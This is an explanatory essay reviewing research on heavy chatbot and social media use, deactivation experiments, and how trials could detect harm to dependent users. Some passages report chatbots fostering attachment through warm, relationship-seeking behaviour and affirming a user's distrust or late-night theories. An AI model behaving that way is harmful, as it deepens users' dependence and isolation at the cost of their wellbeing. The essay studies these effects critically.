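The Character.AI follow-up gives fairly good reason to expect that heavy users will tend to remain heavy users and to treat chatbots more like companions. Folk and Dunn add tentative evidence that loneliness and social use reinforce each other. Neither gives much reason to think that a typical heavy user becomes a lot unhappier within a year.

Daniel may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues fitted one straight line to their whole sample, so a slope of −0.03 SD could reflect a trivial loss for many people or a serious loss for a few. Their longest category for daily use was "more than 3 hours", which puts Daniel in the same group as anyone who chats for ten hours a day.

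They could learn more from the data they already have. The most intense 5% of the 439 returning users are 22 people. If their scores vary about as much as everyone else's, a comparison with the rest of the sample would have a confidence interval of roughly ±0.3 SD. That is precise enough to detect an average loss of 0.95 SD, like the one in the earlier example. But if four of the 22 lost 0.9 SD and the others were unchanged, the average loss would be 0.16 SD, and the comparison would probably not detect it. It would also leave out the heavy users who never returned.

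Even a clear decline among those 22 people would not show that the chatbot caused it. To test that, researchers need to change people's use themselves. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to two weeks without AI assistants and found that their loneliness fell.

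## What research on heavy social media users found

Researchers debated heavy social media use long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They have paid thousands of people to stop using social media, and Facebook staff have compared users' complaints with records of how long they spent on the site.

### Does well-being fall as use rises?

Shakya and Christakis (2017) argued in *A New, More Rigorous Study Confirms* that the more people use Facebook, the worse they feel. They surveyed 5,208 American adults up to three times between 2013 and 2015. Each one-standard-deviation increase in activity, such as clicking "like", was associated with a drop of 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations in self-reported mental health. Pinker told newspaper readers in *Does Facebook Make Us Unhappy and Unhealthy?* that "the more times you click 'like,' the worse you feel".

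The best-known reply came from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). They analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American teenagers in thousands of defensible ways. Digital technology use, including television and games as well as social media, explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

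The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If use explains 0.4% of the variation in well-being, the correlation is √0.004, or about 0.06, so one extra SD of use goes with about 0.06 SD lower well-being. That is within Shakya and Christakis's range, though they studied adults and used different measures. The two sides mostly disagree about whether an association of this size matters. If the relationship is linear, someone three SDs above average in use would score only about 0.2 SD lower in well-being than someone with average use.

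But the line may not be straight, and 0.4% leaves room for serious harm to a few people. Suppose the heaviest 1% of users each lose 0.64 SD and nobody else is affected. The share of variation this explains is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.64² ≈ 0.004,

which is again 0.4%. The potato comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks social media explains why most unhappy teenagers are unhappy. It doesn't tell us whether the heaviest users are all right.

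Direct comparisons between groups of users give conflicting results depending on how researchers analyze the data, according to Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019). Some studies have found that moderate users do better than people who abstain. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022), a study at Facebook, found a small negative correlation between time spent and well-being. The correlation varied with what people believed about Facebook, and it varied more when people estimated their own time than when the researchers used server logs. A survey that asks people how long they spend online may therefore partly measure what they think of the product.

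### Effects that differ from person to person

Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues studied how social media affects individual teenagers, because averages can hide differences between them. For *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent* (2020), they questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After looking at other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt much the same. In a later study of 387 teenagers, the same researchers found little or no effect on self-esteem for 88%, a negative effect for 8% and a positive effect for 4%.

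The researchers compared each teenager with themselves at other times, but a bad day at school could still both lower a girl's mood and lead her to open Instagram. The 2020 findings therefore do not establish a causal effect, as Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. With only about 34 answers from each participant, chance must also account for some of the differences between teenagers.

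If the differences are real, an average would have hidden the 10% of teenagers who felt worse, and a test of heavy users might have missed them too. The percentages describe how teenagers feel after using social media more than they usually do, so someone who uses it for twenty minutes a day can be among the 10%.

### How Facebook's estimate went from 3% to one in eight

In May 2018, researchers at Facebook surveyed 20,505 of the site's American users and matched their answers to four weeks of activity records. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) counted someone as a problematic user only if they reported both a serious effect on sleep, relationships, work or school, or life as a whole, and either very little control over their time on Facebook or great concern about missing posts. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users,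 the researchers estimated that 3.1% met both conditions. They called this an upper bound because stricter definitions require harm in several areas of life.

The Wall Street Journal's *Is Facebook Bad for You?* (November 2021) reported a much higher figure from internal documents, in which the company's researchers estimated that 12.5% of users, or more than 360 million people, had problematic use. That estimate came from a 2019 survey with a broader definition, which included people who reported harm along with either loss of control or feelings of guilt.

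Both figures match what the researchers found, but comparing them directly exaggerates the effect of the definition, because the 3.1% is for the United States and the 12.5% is for the world. The 2019 figure for American users was about 10%, so the like-for-like increase is roughly threefold, not fourfold. Estimates of around 25% for India and the Philippines helped raise the worldwide figure.

| Who counts | Where and when | Share of users |
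|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, plus little control or great concern about missing posts | US, 2018 | 3.1% |
| Spends a lot more time on Facebook than they want to | US, 2018 | 14% |
| Any level of addiction, including "mild" | US, 2018 | 58% |
| Harm, plus guilt or loss of control | US, 2019 | about 10% |
| Harm, plus guilt or loss of control | Worldwide, 2019 | 12.5% |

The 58% figure comes from a summary of court documents by Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group. It is apparently from the same survey as the 3.1%, which the group labels "severe" addiction. Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because there are no agreed criteria for diagnosing it.

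In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury (2021) said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had deliberately widened the definition to understand more kinds of bad experience and build tools for them. In *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), notes released with the survey, Meta added that asking how often people find it difficult to manage their time presupposes that they do, which could inflate the answers. It also cautioned against comparing countries, since people may understand the questions differently. These are fair reasons not to treat one in eight as a count of addicts. But a company looking for people to help has good reason to use a broad definition, and 3.1% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users would still have been 90 million people.

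According to The Wall Street Journal, people who reported problems in the 2018 survey spent 1 hour 36 minutes a day on Facebook, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes for everyone else. When Cheng and colleagues compared people of similar age, gender, number of friends and time since joining, the gap was 21.6%, or 0.28 standard deviations. If time on Facebook followed a bell curve in both groups, with that gap between them, the heaviest tenth of users would include only about 16% of the problematic users, and about 95% of that tenth would not be problematic users. Real hours are more skewed, so these numbers are rough, but a developer who looked only at the heaviest tenth would miss most of the problematic users.

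The women in the survey spent 16% more time on Facebook than the men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use. People who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report it as people who had not. Problematic users also opened Facebook late at night more often. In 2017 an intern at the company had found that "twitchy" users, who logged on often for short sessions, were more likely than others to deactivate their accounts and say the reason was that they spent too much time on Facebook. Their short, frequent sessions seem similar to those of the office worker who checks the tone of every message.

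Problematic users also rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other people rated theirs. The researchers considered whether these users were justifying their habit to themselves, but thought it more likely that they found Facebook useful and also had trouble controlling their use. If that is right, taking Facebook away from everyone who reports a problem would deprive many of them of something they value.

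### What happened when people stopped

None of these surveys shows how Facebook affected its users, so economists ran deactivation experiments, in which they paid randomly chosen users to stop using it.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on quitting Facebook for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. The researchers recruited 2,743 users, asked how much money each would want to stay away, and ran the experiment with the 61% who would accept less than $102. Quitting freed an hour a day for the average person, who spent more time with friends and family and also more time watching television alone. Well-being improved by 0.09 SD. When the researchers instead compared heavier and lighter users at the start of the study, the same difference in hours corresponded to a well-being difference of 0.23 SD, more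 than twice as large. Part of the gap between the two estimates could be slow damage that four weeks away doesn't undo, but unhappy people probably also spend longer on Facebook.

People who reported above-median use did not consistently gain more from quitting Facebook than those who reported less, though the researchers suspected that people had estimated their hours badly. People who were less happy at the start, or who saw less of other people, did gain more, and they also used Facebook more heavily. Hours of use may therefore be an imprecise sign of need, which a researcher could measure directly by asking people how they are doing.

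The experiment provided little evidence about the people who would find it hardest to stop using Facebook. Nearly a fifth of those recruited wanted more than $500 to stop for four weeks, and the $102 limit excluded all of them. Among the people who took part, those who wanted more money responded much like those who wanted less. That is mildly reassuring, but their responses are not much of a guide to how people who wouldn't stop for $500 would respond.

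In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied self-control instead. In 2020 they installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults to record time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and was still 12 minutes a day lower in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that the habit had weakened. Other participants could set daily limits that locked them out of an app, with no reward. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, so they evidently expected to need them.

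From these results, the economists built a model of how much people would use the apps if they always kept to their own plans. They estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reported that this unwanted use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. That 13% therefore accounts for at least 0.13 × 100 = 13 of the average 48 minutes, or more than a quarter of all unwanted use.

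The payments raised well-being by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could be chance. Both also improved a combined score covering addiction, well-being and how closely people's use matched their wishes. That improvement was two to three times as large for people who had scored above the median for addiction, or for wanting to cut down, as for those below it. The researchers reported no similar difference by hours of use. Of all the experiments, this one gives the best reason to judge a product by its dependent users, whom the researchers identified by asking about control over their use.

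The largest experiment was run before the 2020 presidential election in partnership with Meta, which had no power to block the results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter received $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off it for one. The five extra weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users, though the Instagram result was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

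Heavier users did not clearly gain more on either platform. People who felt worse at the start did not either, which counts against the pattern in the 2018 experiment. Among the age and gender groups on Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most, 0.111 SD, and their gain hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for app use. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. But if the result is confirmed, a test of Instagram's heaviest users could miss the group that Instagram harms most.

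These results are weaker evidence about someone like Daniel than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers again split people at the median, so their "heavier" users were half the sample. Suppose quitting had the same effect on everyone except the heaviest 1%, who gained an extra 0.95 SD. That 1% would be 2% of the heavier half, and would raise its average gain by only 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 SD. Judging from the precision of the main results, a difference between the halves would need to be about 0.07 SD to be detectable.

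The same data could support a much sharper test. The heaviest 1% of the Facebook sample is about 200 people, about 54 of whom would have been in the six-week group. Comparing those 54 with the others would give a confidence interval of roughly ±0.3 SD, easily narrow enough to detect an effect of 0.95 SD. The comparison would still leave out anyone who refused to quit for $25 a week.

Meta also tried its own deactivation study. In documents from the lawsuits over addictive design, its staff wrote that people who left Facebook for a week in 2020 felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company then called off the work instead of publishing it. TechCentral.ie's *Meta defends itself against discontinued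 report showing harm from Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta denies suppressing the findings and says it stopped because of concerns about the study. The result points in the same direction as the published experiments, so it would have added little new information, but the episode is a reason to let outsiders run such studies.

### What carries over to chatbots

Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate in chatbots, without assuming that the effects are the same. Their main lesson is that individually acceptable items can add up to something harmful. A feed made up entirely of permissible posts can still give a teenager many reasons to dislike her body. Their example for chatbots is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over several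 weeks the replies may make every other explanation harder for the user to consider. They present this as a possibility to test, and it is a good reason to examine whole histories of use.

Of these lessons, the ones about measurement probably apply best to chatbots, since they have little to do with feeds. Including a question about guilt will raise the number of chatbot users classified as problematic, as it did for Facebook, so a developer could appear to halve the problem by dropping the question. If people who dislike chatbots overestimate how many hours they use them, surveys will make heavy use look more harmful than it is.

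It would be a mistake to apply the effect sizes from social media studies to chatbots. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts and learns from what people click, while a chatbot writes something new for one person, who may have just explained exactly what he is afraid of. If the chatbot has a memory, it can draw on that fear a week later, when he asks about something else. Li and colleagues suggest that these features tie the product's behaviour and the user's more closely together, though they call this a hypothesis. Those closer ties could harm or help the user. If he has told a chatbot that he hasn't slept, it can encourage whatever theory he is working on at 3 a.m., or it can tell him to go to bed.

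Conversations with chatbots also lack an audience. Daniel's messages get no likes and don't appear beside photographs of happier people. If Instagram harms young women mainly through such comparisons, that is no reason to expect the same harm from a chatbot. But an audience can also protect people. A friend who sees a string of strange posts may call, whereas normally only Daniel and the company can see what he tells a chatbot.

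The evidence from Facebook doesn't support the idea that active social media use is healthier than passive use. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) maintained that the effect of social media depends on how people use it, and contrasted passive scrolling with active exchanges between friends. But in the 2018 experiment, active and passive users gained about equally from quitting. In the company's own survey, problematic users spent a smaller share of their time on the news feed than other people did, and sent 62.7% more messages. This evidence doesn't give developers a reason to assume that talking to a chatbot is healthy because it is active.

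Experiments on quitting chatbots also need to account for people switching to other products. People who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who quit Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The small gains from quitting may therefore reflect a swap of one app for another. Someone who gives up a single chatbot can open a rival in seconds, so the ChatGPT deactivation experiment had people give up every AI assistant.

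In one respect, chatbots should be easier to study than social media. A person who quits Facebook while their friends stay loses touch with them, so the experience may be worse than if everyone left together. The 2026 policy brief describes users who would prefer that a platform didn't exist but stay on it for fear of missing out. If Daniel stops using his chatbot, he may miss it badly, but he won't lose touch with friends. An experiment in which individuals quit should therefore come closer to showing what life without the product would be like.

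## Experiments that test whether chatbots cause the harm

Researchers have run three kinds of randomised trial to find out whether chatbots harm their users. Each kind answers a different question.

| What chance decides | Who takes part | Question |
|---|---|---|
| What people spend a few minutes a day on | Volunteers, often with little experience of chatbots | What happens to people who take up a chatbot? |
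| How the chatbot behaves | Anyone willing to talk to it | Does one kind of behaviour do more harm than another? |
| Whether people stop | Existing users | What is the chatbot doing to people who already use it? |

A trial that asks people to stop using a chatbot comes closest to showing what a chatbot does to someone like Daniel, because it is the only kind that has to start with people who already use one habitually. A developer deciding how friendly to make its next model would learn more from a trial that varies the chatbot's behaviour.

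### Assigning people to use ChatGPT

In the OpenAI–MIT trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to choose their own topics, discuss personal ones such as what they were grateful for, or discuss impersonal ones such as the history of technology, which made nine groups in all. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 finished, about 109 in each group.

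Among people who spent similar amounts of time on ChatGPT, those who spoke to it ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These differences were 0.03 to 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. They are also less certain than they look, because the assignment changed how long people talked. Typists averaged 4.4 minutes a day and people with the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen typists with typical users of the expressive voice, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

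In the trial's best-known result, Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time using ChatGPT and found that the top tenths socialised less by the end of the month, felt more dependent on ChatGPT and reported more problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers had not assigned those people to use ChatGPT more, so this result is a correlation. People who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more, and events such as a breakup could have affected both use and socialising. The top tenth also contained more people from the group with an expressive voice and free choice of topic than from any other.

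These "heavy" users also spent far less time with a chatbot than Daniel does. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user among all 981 averaged 28 minutes. Daniel's four hours are almost nine times that. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use throughout the month and saw none.

Every participant used ChatGPT, so if it had made everyone lonelier by the same amount, comparing the nine groups would not have revealed it. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

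Another weakness is that the results leave out 61% of the people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, answered surveys late or didn't keep to typing or speaking as assigned. Most of these people were probably just busy or bored, but the rules would also have excluded anyone who stayed away for three days because a conversation had upset them, which is the kind of harm the trial was meant to detect.

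One later finding from this trial does rest on the random assignment of topics. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that a month of daily conversations shifted people's preferences away from confiding in humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. In separate experiments, they had people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or another participant. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. This change in preference is a plausible first step towards losing friends, though it is not itself such a loss.

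### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) included the comparison that Fang and colleagues lacked. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know; some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend; and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

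Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, even though students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. A developer who asked users how they felt at the end of each chat would have concluded that Sam was helping with loneliness.

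Whether Sam looks harmful depends on what Daniel would do without it. These results give him little reason to stop if he would spend the evening alone with a notebook, but if he would text a friend instead, he loses the benefit of that contact even if the chatbot does nothing bad itself.

The researchers stress that they did not show chatbots to be harmful. Dunn, the senior author, adds that students have many chances to meet people, so a companion like Sam might still help isolated older adults. The trial was also small, with about 100 students in each group, and could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 SD between Sam and the journal. Students also used Sam lightly. Gizmodo reports that they exchanged about eight to ten messages on average, which would take Daniel a few minutes.

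*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. These results count against the idea that companion chatbots hook everyone who tries them, but we can't learn much from them about the people who do get hooked.

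### Varying how friendly the chatbot is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested relationship-seeking, meaning model behaviour that invites a social bond, such as claiming to have feelings or disclosing things about itself. They identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with this behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Adding the pattern while the model ran made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (warmest).

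Participants could have talked the model out of its role if the researchers had only told it in words to be warm or cold. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while Llama with the pattern strongly added or subtracted shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

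The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 started, and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm each person's model was and whether the conversations covered emotional topics or UK policy. About 91% of those who started finished the study, so dropout is much less of a concern here than in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

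Relationship-seeking had no detectable average effect on health. People with warmer models differed from those with colder ones by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects at this level of use, which the UBC trial could not do.

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month 0.06 SD worse in emotional health than those who discussed policy. The emotional group did about as well as 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one session with the model, and the policy group did better than those people. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may replace something more beneficial rather than do direct harm. This is only a suggestion, because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

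Warmer models did change how people felt about the chatbot. On 100-point scales, participants were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were largest at a strength of +0.5 and smaller at +1, where the model seems to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28. A developer that made an extremely gushing model less warm might therefore make people more attached to it.

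### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

Some theories of addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it, because an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this. They measured "liking" by combining participants' ratings, after every session, of how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured "wanting" by asking participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then fitted a straight line to each measure for every participant and grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down.

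| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This profile depends only on the direction of the trends. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 would count the same as someone who had come to resent the chatbot and couldn't bear to lose it. The researchers checked how the size of the trends affected their results, but the 23% figure includes changes of any size.

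The figure is also less surprising than it sounds. Across the whole table, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. People can be sorry that a month's routine is over without being dependent on it. Participants could also fit the profile without losing control of their use or having it harm the rest of their lives, so we can't treat 23% as the share of dependent users.

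The comparison between models is better evidence than the 23%, because chance decided who got which. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm (NNH), which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to be harmed:

NNH = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

A smaller number needed to harm (NNH) is worse. The NNH for warmer models compared with colder ones was 23, a difference in risk of 1 ÷ 23, or 4.3 percentage points. Judging from the reported odds ratio, about 25% of people with warmer models fitted the profile, compared with about 21% of people with colder ones. The NNH was 11 for a warmer model combined with emotional topics, compared with a colder model and policy debates, which corresponds to roughly 27% against 18%.

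The comparison group had a cold chatbot, so the NNH doesn't measure how many people would be better off with no chatbot. It is also a net figure. Out of every 23 people, warmth might have moved one into the profile, or moved five in and four out. And the "harm" it counts is fitting the profile, so all the profile's weaknesses apply to the NNH too.

The NNH of 23 is also imprecise. The researchers tested only whether warmth made the profile more common, which is an easier test to pass than one for a change in either direction. A conventional 95% interval for the 4.3-point difference would run from about 0 to 8.7 points, so the NNH could be 12, or so large that warmth has almost no effect. The combined result is more certain, with a range of roughly 7 to 35.

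So there is fairly good evidence that discussing personal matters with a warm model makes this pattern of feelings more common, even at only ten minutes a day. Nobody has tested whether the pattern turns into dependence at four hours a day.

### Asking ChatGPT users to stop

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319, the comparison group, to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device. The researchers included the one-day break so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study and fewer people would drop out.

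People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD (interval about 0.01 to 0.19). They also saw people in person more often, but their mood and general well-being did not clearly change. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially. About 8% of those who stopped for two weeks described turning to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Ruth, at six minutes a week, would not have qualified for this trial, but she may once have phoned her mother to ask how long to roast a chicken. If chatbots cause loneliness by replacing such contact, the harm could reach people who never confide in them.

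By the final survey, 74% of the one-day group and 86% of the two-week group remained, perhaps because the one-day group had only $5.71 to gain from stopping, compared with $80. If the extra people who left the one-day group were growing less lonely, their leaving would have made the group look lonelier. To create the whole 0.10 SD difference, their loneliness would have to have improved by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed, which is hard to believe. But an extra improvement of about 0.1 SD would be enough to make the interval include zero. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropouts, so the effect is probably real, but the experiment needs repeating.

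The most relevant result for choosing between standards is that people's daily time on AI made no detectable difference to how much stopping helped them. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer gained more from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a standard based on daily hours could overlook some of the people most affected, since someone who has used ChatGPT for half an hour a day since 2022 might be more affected than someone who started last month and uses it all evening.

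There are other possible explanations, since early adoption was not randomly assigned and early adopters may differ in age, job or temperament. The researchers also relied on people's own estimates of their daily time, which could hide a real pattern. Even if those estimates were accurate, the result for daily time does not rule one out. If that result was about as precise as the one for length of use, the benefit of stopping could have grown or shrunk by up to 0.09 SD for each extra SD of daily use. Assuming a linear relationship, the benefit for someone three SDs above average in daily use could be 0.27 SD larger than for someone with average use.

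### Who would stop for $40 a week?

To join the trial, people had to accept $40 a week to give up AI. Daniel spends 28 hours a week with his chatbot, so he would be paid about $1.43 for each hour he gave up. The programmer who works with one for nine hours a day could lose far more than $40 by falling behind. The office worker who panics when the service is down might refuse any sum that researchers could afford. This rule probably excluded many dependent users, along with some heavy users who simply find AI valuable.

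Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people, of whom 2,895 were willing to accept the payment and 1,250 met all the criteria. These counts don't show how many people met every other criterion but refused the money, or how much those people used ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to dependent users. Dependent users might gain the most from stopping, because AI has taken over more of their lives, but they might also be miserable for two weeks, because withdrawal is distressing and they have nobody else to talk to.

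Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 49 used AI when they weren't supposed to, although it cost them an $80 bonus. Some may have been dependent on it. But the researchers can't estimate how stopping would have affected these 49 by comparing them with the one-day group, because nobody knows which members of that group would also have broken a two-week ban.

A future trial could include people who wouldn't stop for a small payment by asking everyone how much money they would want to stop using the chatbot, then offering them randomly chosen amounts. If some people who want $300 are offered $300 and others aren't, researchers can estimate the effect on people who wouldn't stop for $40. The 2018 Facebook experiment also asked people for their price but excluded everyone whose price was above its limit. Some people would still refuse any offer, and researchers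 should report how many there were and how heavily they used the chatbot.

### Why large trials have few heavy users

Even a trial that excluded nobody might be too small to reveal harm to its heaviest users. Suppose 1,000 people take part, with half in each of two arms. The smallest effect that the trial is likely to detect is about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*) SD,

where *n* is the number of people in each arm. The 2.8 combines 1.96, for the usual 5% error rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

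| Who the researchers compare | People in each arm | Smallest effect they are likely to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 0.18 SD |
| Heaviest tenth | 50 | 0.56 SD |
| Heaviest hundredth | 5 | 1.77 SD |

An average loss of 0.4 SD among the heaviest tenth of users would be serious, but this trial would probably not detect it, either in that group or in the overall mean, which would fall by only 0.04 SD.

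Researchers can detect smaller effects by measuring well-being before the trial and adjusting for it. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable effects shrink by 40%, to 0.11 SD overall and 0.34 SD in the heaviest tenth. The trial by Zhao and colleagues had this advantage, but judging from the precision of its main result, it could have detected only effects of about 0.4 SD or more in its heaviest tenth, four times the average effect it found.

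Researchers would need 1,000 people from the heaviest tenth of users to detect an effect of 0.18 SD without such adjustments. Recruiting 1,000 heavy users directly is far cheaper than recruiting 10,000 ordinary users and studying only the heaviest tenth.

### Measuring use before assignment

Researchers also have to decide who counts as a heavy user before they assign people to chatbots. Suppose they give 500 people a warm chatbot and 500 a cold one, and neither affects loneliness. Lonely people like talking to the warm one, so 30 of its 50 heaviest users are lonely. The cold one appeals mainly to people with work to do, so only 10 of its 50 heaviest users are lonely. If lonely people score 1 SD higher on loneliness than everyone else, the warm chatbot's heaviest users will average 0.6 SD above people who aren't lonely, and the cold one's will average 0.2 SD above them. A researcher who compared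 the two groups of heavy users would wrongly conclude that warmth makes heavy users 0.4 SD lonelier.

Selecting people by something the chatbot itself influenced is a mistake. If researchers instead rank people by their use in the three months before the trial, random assignment will spread lonely people evenly between the two chatbots. Trials where some people stop using chatbots have to rank by earlier use, because those who stop have no later use to measure. Zhao and colleagues did this well by asking about daily use and length of use beforehand, then randomising people within blocks so that both groups had similar mixtures of users.

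A trial that ranks people by their use in March will count someone as a light user even if the chatbot's warmth makes them a heavy user by May. To study how people become heavy users, researchers can treat the amount of use as an outcome and check whether the warm chatbot produces more four-hour users than the cold one. This comparison is fair because it includes everyone in each group.

### The worst scores and the people who have them

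Researchers can look at the people who do worst instead of ranking people by use. For example, they might compare the lowest tenth of well-being scores in the chatbot group with the lowest tenth in the group without one. Statisticians call the difference between the groups at a given point in the ranking a quantile effect. It is usually not the same as the effect on the worst-off people.

Imagine five people with these well-being scores:

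| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| With the chatbot | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The chatbot helps Ana by 4 points and harms Dev by 4. The lowest score is 2 with or without the chatbot, so the quantile effect at the bottom is zero. In a real trial, researchers score one group with the chatbot and a different group without it, so they could not tell that Ana and Dev had changed places. A quantile effect is the effect on particular people only if the chatbot leaves everyone in the same order, and a chatbot that helps some people and harms others may well reorder them.

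Quantile effects can still show that a chatbot harmed somebody. Suppose 10% of people without the chatbot score below 30, a level that doctors consider worrying, and 14% of people with it do. Then the chatbot must have pushed at least 4% of people below 30. The true share could be as high as 14%, if the chatbot also lifted over that line the 10% who would otherwise have been below it. A developer can't tell from these two percentages where in that range the share lies, but if the trial was large enough, it can be confident that the share isn't zero.

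To learn about the people who were already badly off, researchers should rank everyone by well-being before the trial and then compare the lowest tenth across the two groups, so that they compare the same kinds of people. Ana and Dev would fall into different parts of the ranking, provided their earlier scores were a good guide.

### A trial that could settle the matter ethically

The most direct experiment would have Ruth talk to a chatbot for four hours a night for a year. No ethics board should allow it, and we would mainly learn about people paid to do something they don't want to do. Suddenly taking Daniel's chatbot away would also be risky if he depends on it and has no one else to turn to.

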